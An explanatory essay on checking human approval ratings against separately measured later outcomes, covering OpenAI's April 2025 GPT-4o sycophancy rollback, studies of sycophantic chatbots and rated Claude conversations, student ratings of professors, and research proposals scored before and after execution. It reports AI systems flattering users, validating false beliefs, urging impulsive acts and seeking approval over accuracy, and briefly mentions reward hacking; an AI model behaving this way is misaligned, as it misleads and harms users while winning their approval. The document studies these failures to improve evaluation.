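# Checking human approval ratings against later outcomes before they allocate resources

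## What the check is for

Ratings often decide where resources go. A funding panel scores grant applications and funds the ones with the best scores. A company counts the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give its chatbot and trains the next version on the result. These ratings are approval signals, which are subjective human judgements of an item (a thumbs-up, a vote, a score) given before anybody knows the item's consequences. The funder or the company usually wants good results later, and high ratings may or may not predict them. An organisation can find out by measuring the later results separately and comparing them with the ratings before it uses the ratings to allocate money, computing time or training.

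### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company relied on user approval without checking it against later outcomes. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The next day it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day.

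In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users also sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI came to believe that the update's changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

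OpenAI does not blame the thumbs data alone for the problem. The same update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports more bluntly that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on the exchanges that users liked. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would be needed to measure how much that data contributed.

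Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat performance, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI recalls concern about tone and style with no explicit mention of sycophancy, while three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for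 the model's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its deployment process, and it launched the new version after weighing the favourable results against the testers' unease.

OpenAI trained a model partly on what users liked and then tested it largely by whether users liked it. Such a test cannot reveal a gap between pleasing people and helping them, because a model that only pleases people will do well in both training and testing. The offline evaluations measured other things, but none measured the behaviour that went wrong.

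A tester's feeling that a model is slightly off is an approval signal, like a user's rating, because it is a subjective judgement that comes before the consequences. OpenAI moved some way toward trusting expert testers over users when it promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block launches on such evidence even when A/B tests look good. The testers were right in April 2025, but one case cannot show how often they are right, and user feedback was among the signals that alerted the company within days of the release. OpenAI had no record of how well either kind of judgement had predicted the results it cared about.

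### Terms

Downstream value is the later result an organisation wants its allocation to produce, measured without using the rating. For a chatbot that gives advice, it might be whether the advice proved correct, or whether the person who followed it was better off a month later. For a research grant, it might be a finding that other groups can reproduce.

A proxy is a quicker or cheaper measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. An approval signal becomes a proxy as soon as someone uses it to allocate resources, but many proxies don't involve opinions. OpenAI describes its offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model is, and medical researchers often measure cholesterol instead of deaths from heart disease.

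An outcome is held-out if nobody has used it to produce, tune or select the signal under test and the raters have not seen it. New data alone are not enough. The thumbs-up counts from OpenAI's A/B test were new and came from people using a new version of the model, but they were the same kind of judgement that had gone into training, so they could confirm that the training had worked as intended but not that the intention was sound.

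A gate is a test, fixed in advance, that a signal must pass before it may influence an allocation. Fixing the test in advance lets a company decide how to handle conflicting evidence before it has a reason to prefer a particular answer. OpenAI instead had to decide what a conflict between its testers and its metrics should mean only once the conflict arose, with a finished update waiting for release.

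Correlation, usually written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit have a correlation of 1, since each can be calculated exactly from the other and they rise together. A correlation of −1 is an equally exact relation, but one measure falls as the other rises. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relation, so high values of one measure don't tend to occur with either high or low values of the other.

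Intermediate correlations are easier to picture as the chance that, of two items drawn at random, the one with the higher rating also has the better outcome. If ratings and outcomes jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians. The chance is 50% at a correlation of 0, about 60% at 0.3, 67% at 0.5 and roughly 80% at 0.8. A correlation of 0.3 therefore beats a coin toss by about ten percentage points for a random pair. That can help considerably over hundreds of decisions, though many individual decisions will still be wrong.

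### Why approval and value come apart

The simplest reason for the check is that a rater scores an item before its consequences arrive, so the score rests on a prediction, and the item itself can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by letting *U* be the value a person eventually gets. The immediate rating reflects the expected value of *U* under the person's beliefs about the world, while their welfare depends on *U* in the actual world. A chatbot that makes those beliefs more optimistic without changing the world raises the rating without raising *U*, and it lowers *U* if the person then acts on the false belief.

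Two hundred people took part in a test of the idea in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking a chatbot. Half talked to a model trained on immediate feedback, and the other half to a model trained on feedback given after a simulation of the purchase and its result. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

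| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots look the same on immediate ratings. The utility scale assigns −1 to a purchase that fails the requirement, 0 to no purchase, and a higher score to a suitable purchase the closer its price is to that of the cheapest suitable option, so the average customer of the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing. Liang and colleagues found a significant correlation between people's immediate ratings and their utility for the second chatbot but not for the first. With about a hundred people per chatbot, they could have missed a weak correlation. The training feedback also came from a language model playing the user, so the experiment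 shows how real people rate the resulting chatbots but doesn't show what the chatbots would have learned from real people's ratings.

Another reason is that raters respond to how an item looks and sounds, and some of that has no bearing on its worth. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that language models trained on human ratings can sound confident when they are wrong, and that people may reward the confidence. It adds that raters often see only part of the relevant information, that those paid per item have a reason to hurry, and that people can judge hard questions poorly even with full information and plenty of time. Outside AI, *The Language of Approval* (2025) examined which patterns of wording go with upvotes in online communities. Posts full of questions from people seeking help had lower odds of a high score, so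 someone who needs an answer may have to write in a style that is less likely to score well.

A link between wording and votes does not prove that voters misjudge quality, since clear writing can be part of what makes a post valuable. But a rating combines the quality of the writing with the quality of the idea, so it can't be used to tell whether a well-written research proposal came from a clear idea or only from a practised writer.

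Other raters judge accurately by their own standards but want something different from what the organisation wants. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people preferred and trusted AI models that validated them unconditionally, even though conversations with such models made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Their ratings may have been an accurate record of what they enjoyed.

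In practice it can be hard to tell whether approval reflects manner or substance. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement (the "objective" version), one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, the baseline, had no such instructions. On a benchmark in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with 81.9% of answers correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lowest for satisfaction and for respect, where it scored 3.66 out of 5 against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They showed no significant preference between the baseline and the strongly sycophantic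 version, although the two differed by about 50 percentage points in accuracy on the benchmark. A separate group of 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and a language model's grades of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

The study is limited because its accuracy figures and ratings come from different tasks, so nobody rated the answers that were scored for accuracy. The instructions changed warmth and tone as well as agreement, so participants may have disliked the disagreement itself or only the way the objective version expressed it.

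Evidence from ordinary use suggests that ratings respond to harm once the rater has noticed it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled more than 500,000 interactions with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and these received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The share was well below average in conversations with signs, often including regret, that the user had already acted against their own values. It stayed above average in conversations with signs that the user had taken on false beliefs, presumably because a person who still holds a false belief sees no reason to complain. The data are observational. Users chose whether to leave feedback, each rating covers a whole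 conversation, and no one knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

That pattern is relevant to the remedy OpenAI chose. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Asking users later helps with the timing problem but does little for a user who remains both satisfied and mistaken. In a later post, OpenAI described work on measuring how useful ChatGPT is in practice over longer periods, not just whether users immediately like an answer, which comes closer to an outcome separate from approval.

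Approval and value may not always diverge, and the gap may vary in size when they do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences between AI responses. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied between collections, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was the appropriate response. The study concludes that any pressure towards agreement depends on the subject, on whether the user's claim is valid and on how the raters worked. An organisation therefore cannot apply a standard discount to its own ratings and has to measure the gap itself.

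### An example, and the order of the work

A hypothetical laboratory receives 600 research proposals for improving its AI system, and staff rate every one. The laboratory normally gives the top-rated tenth, here 60 proposals, a full-scale computing run, and it wants to know whether this makes good use of its computers. It draws 120 of the 600 proposals by lottery, regardless of rating, and runs them all at full scale. The outcome for each proposal is the measured improvement over the existing system.

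The lottery is there because a laboratory that runs only its 60 favourites learns nothing about how the 540 proposals it rejected would have turned out, and some of those might have done better. A draw of one in five should bring in about 12 proposals from the top tenth and 108 from the rest. Those 120 runs are twice as many as the laboratory would normally pay for from a pool of this size. The results are held-out as long as the staff rate the proposals before any run finishes and nobody adjusts the scoring to fit the results.

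The laboratory has to write down what counts as improvement, on which tests and after how long, before it sees any results. If it chose afterwards, it could settle, perhaps unintentionally, on whichever measure made the staff look most perceptive. The laboratory then compares the 120 ratings with the 120 outcomes to see how closely they agree.

Even if higher-rated proposals had done better in the lottery, that would not show that raising a proposal's rating improves its outcome. A writing course for the laboratory's researchers, for example, might raise the ratings of every proposal without improving the ideas. To find out whether outcomes rise with ratings, the laboratory has to run an experiment in which it raises the ratings of some proposals and not others, then compares their outcomes.

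The laboratory next decides how much agreement is enough and how much weight to give the rating. Both depend on what it would do otherwise. It might hand out runs by lottery, or try each idea on a small scale first, and a rating that improves on one of these may not improve on the other once the laboratory counts the staff hours spent on rating. The laboratory sets the gate at this step, committing to the rule before it opens the 120 results and applying it afterwards.

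A rating that passes the check still needs monitoring, because once researchers know that the score decides who gets a run, they have a reason to tailor their proposals to it, much as AI systems in training sometimes find unintended ways to earn reward (reward hacking). The laboratory therefore keeps choosing some proposals for full-scale runs by lottery in later rounds and compares ratings with outcomes again.

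If the agreement weakens, the laboratory demotes the rating, first to a lower weight and if necessary to none. Demotion is easier if the laboratory has kept the weight of its staff rating as a separate setting, because it can then lower that setting and leave the rest of its procedure in place. OpenAI had to withdraw a whole update, including whatever was sound in its other changes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version it restored was itself one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

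## What earlier comparisons of ratings and outcomes found

The hypothetical laboratory can form some idea of what to expect before it opens its 120 results, because researchers have compared ratings with later outcomes elsewhere. The longest record comes from universities, where students rate their teachers and committees use the ratings in decisions about hiring, pay and promotion. More recent studies have followed research ideas from first review to finished experiment, and have looked for signs of harm in chatbot conversations that users had rated. These studies mostly measure item-level agreement, which is how far higher-rated items have better outcomes. The main correlations run from about −0.3 to almost 0.6, although some small studies of student ratings have reported values above 0.9 or below −0.9. Much of that spread arises because researchers chose different outcomes and compared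 different numbers of items.

### Professors at the Air Force Academy

A professor's ratings are usually hard to compare with what the students learned. Students often choose their professors, so a popular teacher may get good exam results simply by attracting able students. Professors often set and mark their own exams, which makes grades a poor measure of learning. A student who has had a bad first course can also avoid the subject afterwards, leaving no later results to examine.

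Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided these problems by using records from the United States Air Force Academy, where every student takes about 30 compulsory core courses. The registrar's algorithm spreads women and then recruited male athletes evenly across the sections of a course, and assigns students within each group to professors at random. All professors teaching a course use the same syllabus and exam. In mathematics, one professor marks the first question for all students and another marks the second, so a lenient marker cannot raise only their own class's marks. Students with a bad calculus professor must still take the later courses that build on calculus, even if they major in the humanities.

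The records covered 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. Carrell and West ran 160 statistical checks for sections with unusually strong or weak students, and four failed at the 5% level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. They also found that the professors of later courses had no apparent effect on the grades students had already earned in introductory calculus. Such an effect would have meant that students weren't randomly assigned to professors.

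The main analysis concerns introductory calculus, where individual professors set no quizzes or assignments. For each calculus professor, Carrell and West estimated two kinds of "value added". One was how much better the professor's students did in calculus than similar students with other professors. The other was how much better the same students later did in compulsory courses that require calculus, such as physics, statistics and aeronautics. They ranked the professors on each measure and compared the rankings with the average score students gave each professor for effectiveness in helping them learn.

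Student ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with value added in calculus and −0.31 with value added in the later courses. By the conversion given earlier, the higher-rated of two professors had the better calculus results about 62% of the time, but the better later results only about 40% of the time. Choosing calculus professors at random would therefore have led to better results in the later courses than choosing them by student rating.

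The other questions on the evaluation form gave similar results. Professors whose students gave high ratings for how much they had learned tended to have students who did well in calculus but poorly afterwards. The professor whose students did worst afterwards ranked sixth on student ratings and seventh on calculus results.

Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. All professors at the Academy see the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may teach closely to it while the more experienced ones cover the subject more broadly. Consistent with this account, professors with more than three years' experience had value added about 0.8 standard deviations lower than their colleagues in calculus and about 0.7 standard deviations higher in the later courses. But students who got a disappointing calculus grade may also have worked harder afterwards, in which case the low-rated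 professors would deserve less credit for the students' later success.

The negative correlation is uncertain. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' scores by only about 5% of a standard deviation, both in calculus and in later courses, so the rankings rest on small differences. The two value-added rankings have a correlation of −0.68, but the variances and covariance in the underlying statistical model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the confidence interval for the covariance includes zero. Teaching well for the exam and teaching well for the long run may therefore not be near opposites. All six student-rating questions that Carrell and West report had a negative relation with later results, but only three were significant at the 5% level, and the six are not independent tests because they concern the same professors.

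In the abstract of an earlier version, a 2008 working paper, Carrell and West more cautiously described student evaluations across all subjects as "poor predictors" of achievement in follow-on courses. This weaker claim has different consequences, because a college that rewards professors based on a poor predictor wastes money, while one that uses a negative predictor rewards the wrong people. The working paper also covered chemistry and physics, where professors could set some of their own assignments and mark their own students' exams. Calculus is therefore the cleaner test, but it is one course at one military college. The evidence that ratings fail to predict later results is broader than the evidence that higher ratings predict worse results.

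### The dispute over student ratings

Most research on student ratings compares them only with scores on the final exam of the course that the students rated. The standard design uses a course with many sections, each with its own instructor, and gives every section the same exam. Researchers correlate the sections' average ratings with their average exam scores, so the sample size is the number of sections, not the number of students.

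Supporters of student ratings argue that nobody else watches a teacher for a whole term, so students are well placed to say how much they learned. Critics reply that ratings mostly reflect satisfaction, which also depends on the grades students expect, whether the course was compulsory, and whether they like the instructor's accent. There is also evidence that people who are weak at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it, so the students who learned least may be the worst judges of their own learning.

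For decades the evidence seemed to favour supporters of student ratings. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 such comparisons in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.43 between overall instructor ratings and student achievement. He concluded that students are fairly good at telling teachers apart by how much they have learned. In 1989 Kenneth Feldman reported correlations as high as 0.57 for specific qualities such as preparation and organisation. Textbooks for new professors repeated the conclusion.

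Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reexamined the original studies and argued that small samples and selective publication had produced most of the agreement. Over a third of Cohen's studies had ten sections or fewer, and some had only five. With five sections, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.5 about one time in five, and a correlation must exceed roughly 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 0.2 for 100 sections. If journals prefer significant results, they will mostly publish small studies with very large correlations, and the average of the published studies will be too high.

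Some small published studies reported correlations above 0.9, which are hardly possible for measures as noisy as ratings and exams, while larger studies tended to find much weaker ones. Cohen had also given every study the same weight, so one with five sections counted as much as one with 75. To correct for the influence of small studies, Uttl and colleagues compared each study's correlation with its precision and extended the trend to a hypothetical study so large that chance would play no part. They did this for Cohen's and Feldman's collections, for a 2009 meta-analysis by Dennis Clayson, and for a new collection of 97 studies.

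| Collection of studies | Average correlation before correction | After correction for small studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, overall instructor rating | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Feldman, preparation and organisation | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Clayson, overall instructor rating | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| New collection, all 97 studies | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| New collection, 34 studies that adjust for prior ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

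The last row of the table addresses a separate problem, which is that nearly all of these studies didn't randomly assign students to sections. A section of well-prepared students may do better in the exam and also enjoy the course more, which would produce a correlation even if the instructor made no difference. In a model that compared studies by whether they adjusted for prior ability, the average correlation was 0.30 without the adjustment and 0.12 with it, before any correction for small studies.

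Across all 97 studies, Uttl and colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.12 between student ratings and learning, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.21. That interval excludes zero, but their abstract reports no significant correlation across all the studies. Their conclusion that ratings and learning are unrelated depends on the 34 studies that adjusted for ability, where the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.07.

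The results of those 34 studies also vary by more than chance would explain. The five largest, with 75 to 190 sections each, all adjusted for ability and found correlations of 0.04, −0.26, −0.09, 0.21 and 0.29. The first three come from a single article on economics courses. An average near zero may therefore combine courses where ratings are useful with courses where they are misleading. The correction for small studies also has a weakness, because it assumes that the difference between small and large studies is an artefact. If students in small courses do judge their teachers better, perhaps because they know them better, the correction removes a real effect.

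An overview that combined nine earlier meta-analyses, covering 193 studies, found an overall correlation of 0.26 and concluded that student ratings appear to be valid and largely free from gender bias. That figure averages the relation between ratings and all the variables the meta-analyses examined, which included much more than learning, so it and the corrected figure of 0.12 don't estimate the same quantity. Combining meta-analyses also doesn't remove bias in the underlying studies.

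The two camps differ in how much they trust small studies, whether they insist on adjusting for ability, and what they average. The Air Force Academy results, which are not among the 97 studies, complicate the sceptical position. The Academy assigned students at random, which controls for ability better than statistical adjustment can, and the correlation between ratings and same-course results was still 0.36. Students may well be somewhat able to identify the teachers who will help them with the exam. But nearly all of this argument concerns the exam at the end of the course, and the Academy's students did worse in later courses when their calculus professors had been popular, so settling the argument would not be enough for a college that wants lasting knowledge.

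### Research ideas before and after execution

Reviewers who score a research proposal can judge only the proposal itself, as can the hypothetical laboratory's staff. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such scores match later outcomes by paying researchers to carry out the proposed ideas. In an earlier study, the same group had collected ideas from human experts and from an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from had scored the AI's ideas higher on average.

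For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, 19 of them from humans and 24 from the AI system. The organisers assigned each researcher a random idea from their preferred topics without revealing its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, also unaware of the source, scored the finished papers and code on scales from 1 to 10.

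| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell by one to two points on all four measures. The human ideas' overall score fell by about 0.6 points, and their other three scores barely changed. The difference between the AI and human declines was statistically significant on every measure. The AI ideas had scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and scored lower on all four afterwards, although the human ideas' final lead was not significant when each idea counted once. A funder relying on the first scores would have favoured the AI ideas and ended up with projects that were no better, and quite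 possibly worse.

Reviewers could have ranked the human ideas poorly even though the average scores stayed steady. An organisation that funds the top tenth of its proposals depends on that ranking, so Si and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the ideas' scores before and after execution. For human ideas it was −0.08 on novelty, 0.21 on excitement, 0.02 on effectiveness and 0.16 overall. For AI ideas, the correlations on the same measures were −0.02, −0.32, 0.17 and −0.09.

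None of these correlations differs reliably from zero, so the study gives no evidence that reviewers could pick out the better ideas within either group. But it included too few ideas to rule out that they could. The correlation of 0.17 for the effectiveness of AI ideas, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54.

The study covered only 43 ideas because of the cost. It paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus and reviewers $50 a review, which came to roughly $120,000, not counting computing.

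Part of the drop came from plans that proved impractical. The AI system often proposed experiments in which native speakers or other experts would judge a model's output. One such plan impressed reviewers in the first round, but the researcher who carried it out replaced the human judges with a language model to save money and time, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for having no human evaluation. Researchers made this kind of change to six of the 24 AI ideas. When Si and colleagues left out those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

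Judging by the reviewers' comments, a larger cause was that first-round scores partly reflected how good an idea would be if it worked, with little allowance for the chance that it wouldn't. Reviewers often wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded, then scored it more or less as though they would. In the second round, they could see whether the method had beaten simpler alternatives. They also noticed missing comparisons, weak experimental design and high computing costs, which they had rarely mentioned when they had only the proposal.

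The later scores are still human opinions. Reviewers had the results and the code, so their effectiveness scores rest on much better evidence than the first scores did. But excitement is a matter of taste even when the results are known, and nobody measured whether other researchers went on to use the work. The second group of reviewers also came from much the same community as the first. If the two groups share tastes unrelated to quality, their scores should agree more with each other than the first scores would with an independent outcome. That makes the weak correlations more worrying for anyone who allocates money based on proposals.

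The ideas were all about prompting, or finding better ways to word the instructions given to a language model, and all had to be feasible within three months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the gap between AI and human ideas may be larger or smaller for newer systems. The reviewers' difficulty in predicting results from a proposal doesn't depend on the model in the same way.

### Thumbs-up and the risk of harm

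Sharma and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence. They found an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings in Claude conversations that a classifier had flagged for "disempowerment potential", the risk of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Examples include an assistant that confirms a user's belief in a plot against them, and a user who has the assistant write every message to a romantic partner and sends them unchanged.

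The classifier measures the risk of disempowerment, not realised harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this risk to a patient's dependence on a doctor for both information and treatment. That dependence creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor acts in the patient's interest. Similarly, a person who asks Claude to write a difficult message may get exactly the message they wanted to send. Their thumbs-up would then accurately reflect good service, even though the classifier had flagged the conversation.

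Evidence of actual harm is much scarcer. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.048% contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Another 0.018% contained signs, such as expressions of regret, that the user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets following a chatbot's advice has little reason to return to the same conversation and say so.

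The classifier also adds uncertainty because it is a language model reading transcripts. Its rating was within one level of the human rating in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier could meet that standard and still often confuse mild cases with moderate ones, and the threshold for flagging is between those two levels.

The study also suggests how a preference for risky answers could enter training. Developers often score a chatbot's answers during training with a preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more disempowerment potential. A company that trains on these scores could therefore reward risky behaviour without using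 thumbs-up ratings directly. We cannot tell from the thumbs ratings or the classifier whether users end up worse off.

### When ratings tracked the outcome

Ratings predicted outcomes better when the raters had already seen something close to the outcome. The Academy's students rated their professors after a term of calculus, and their ratings correlated moderately with calculus results. Reviewers who had only a proposal had to imagine the experiment, and their scores had little detectable relation to later scores. Likewise, approval of Claude was below average where users had already acted against their values.

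Experience of the item was not enough to make ratings a good guide to later outcomes, though. The same students had experienced their professors' teaching, yet higher ratings went with worse results in later courses. The likely reason is that preparing students for the calculus exam takes teaching time away from preparing them for engineering. A rating based on the immediate result should also predict the later one if the same effort serves both, but if the two compete, it can favour whoever sacrifices the later result. OpenAI's GPT-4o update involved a similar conflict, since flattery pleased users but made the advice less sound.

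Before it collects any data, the laboratory can look for this conflict by asking whether a researcher could change a proposal so that it becomes more attractive but the full-scale run becomes less likely to succeed. For example, the researcher could promise an experiment that nobody can afford. Choosing an ambitious method with a small chance of working may have the same effect, unless the laboratory asks staff to score the chance of success separately from the size of the reward.

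Reviewers' average scores fell sharply for AI ideas but not for human ideas, so a score of 6 did not mean the same thing for both. If an AI system wrote some of the laboratory's 600 proposals, the laboratory should compare ratings with results separately for AI and human proposals. A single correlation for the whole pool could hide a systematic bias in the ratings toward one source.

Based on this evidence, the laboratory has little reason to expect a correlation much above 0.3 between ratings and outcomes, even with good raters. Its staff judge proposals that nobody has tried yet, so the research-ideas study is the closest precedent, and a correlation near zero would not be surprising. At a correlation of 0.1, the higher-rated of two proposals would have the better outcome about 53% of the time.

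## Choosing the outcome and keeping it separate from the rating

A correlation of 0.1 or 0.3 is easy to create or destroy by accident. If the staff who rated the laboratory's proposals also judge the results, or if their favourites get more computing time, ratings and outcomes will agree even if the raters have no foresight. If the chosen outcome is a poor measure of what the laboratory wants, good ratings will look useless. The laboratory therefore has to decide what to measure and who will measure it before the first run starts.

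### What makes a usable outcome

The outcome should be close to the purpose of the allocation, which is hard when people disagree about the purpose. Medical schools, for example, want to select people who will become good doctors, but there is no consensus on what a good doctor is. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on machine learning in medical selection, calls this "the criterion problem" and notes that researchers have often used supervisors' ratings to validate selection tests. A supervisor's rating comes later than an entrance interview, but it is still an opinion, and a student's confident manner may impress both the interviewer and the supervisor.

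A measure that involves no opinion can also fail to capture what it is meant to measure. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns about proxies and mentions using health-care costs to estimate how much care people need. A sick person who rarely gets to see a doctor has low costs, so they would look healthy by this measure.

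Some purposes need more than one measure. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tests AI agents that plan laboratory experiments on a limited budget. An agent orders measurements of possible designs, such as catalysts or alloys, over several rounds and then delivers a model that predicts how well untested designs will perform. To succeed, it must find enough good designs and rank the untested ones well enough. Only 51 of 180 trials met both requirements. In another 34 the agent found enough good designs but ranked the untested ones poorly, and in 29 it did the reverse. Anyone who counted only discoveries would have recorded those 34 trials as successes.

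The outcome also has to be measurable for items that the raters disliked. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) studies 10,625 rejected submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Many rejected papers later appear elsewhere and collect citations, so their outcomes can be measured, but Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the submissions. The rest may have done unusually badly, or may have appeared under titles that were hard to match. The hypothetical laboratory faces a similar problem if some runs crash. It should count a proposal that cannot produce a working system as no improvement, because dropping it would make the low-rated group look better than it was.

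Neither the raters nor the people they rate should be able to influence the measurement. In Wen and Liu's benchmark, the laboratory service keeps its own record of every experiment, which the agent cannot alter, and a separate program with no network access does the grading. The hypothetical laboratory can similarly hide its test questions from the researchers whose proposals it runs.

Finally, the result has to arrive in time to be useful, which often conflicts with the need for a meaningful outcome. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) compares possible outcomes for trials of funding lotteries. A panel's decision time is objective and quick to measure, but the public may not care about it. Exceptional scientific advances matter a great deal, but they are so rare that a trial would need many projects and many years. The choice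 of outcome also affects the sample size. A funder with 100 applications and a 10% success rate can study the novelty of 100 proposals but the productivity of only ten finished projects. Stafford and colleagues consider it critical to declare the exact measure in advance.

### When the final result takes years

An organisation that cannot wait for the final result has to use an earlier one, and even one that seems a good measure may be just another proxy. At the Air Force Academy, for example, professors who looked best when judged by their students' calculus exam results tended to look worse when judged by those students' later results.

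The organisation can sometimes check the early result against older projects whose final results are known. This works poorly if the organisation abandoned projects that started badly, because nobody knows how many of them would have recovered. A safer method is to keep following a random sample of current projects after using their early results, and then compare those with the final results.

The laboratory's chosen outcome is also an early result, since the laboratory ultimately wants a better system for its users. An idea that helps on its own may add nothing when combined with other changes. The laboratory could pick 30 of the 120 proposals at random and retest them a year later on the system it is using by then. It should use fresh test questions, because reusing the old ones could introduce the same chance errors into both measurements and make them seem to agree more than they do.

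Every item also needs the same amount of time to succeed. Wang counted each paper's citations over a fixed period from the year of its conference, so papers from 2017 did not have longer to collect citations than papers from 2024. The length of that period may matter too. Papers chosen by their average review score had an advantage of 6.6 percentile points in citations over papers drawn at random when Wang counted citations over two years, and 11.1 points over three. Part of the increase may come from the papers themselves, since the three-year figure leaves out the most recent conferences.

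### When the raters also judge the results

Someone who scored a proposal highly has a reason to see its results favourably, even if they try to be fair. Medical researchers have studied this problem in clinical trials, where the people assessing patients may know who received the new treatment. Hiding this information from them is called blinding.

The effect depends on how much judgement the measurement requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial methods, found practically no average difference between blinded and unblinded assessment when it combined objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective outcomes alone, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefits. When the outcome was a yes-or-no judgement, the odds ratios from unblinded trials were about 36% more favourable to the treatment (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).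 *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (2014) considers bias unlikely for deaths from any cause, because an assessor can hardly be mistaken about whether a patient has died.

These comparisons are mostly between different groups of trials, and the unblinded trials may have other weaknesses. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later meta-analysis, rates the certainty of such evidence as low. It places more confidence in three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials, which also found that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits. An organisation should not count on removing the bias afterwards, because no statistical technique can do so reliably, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*.

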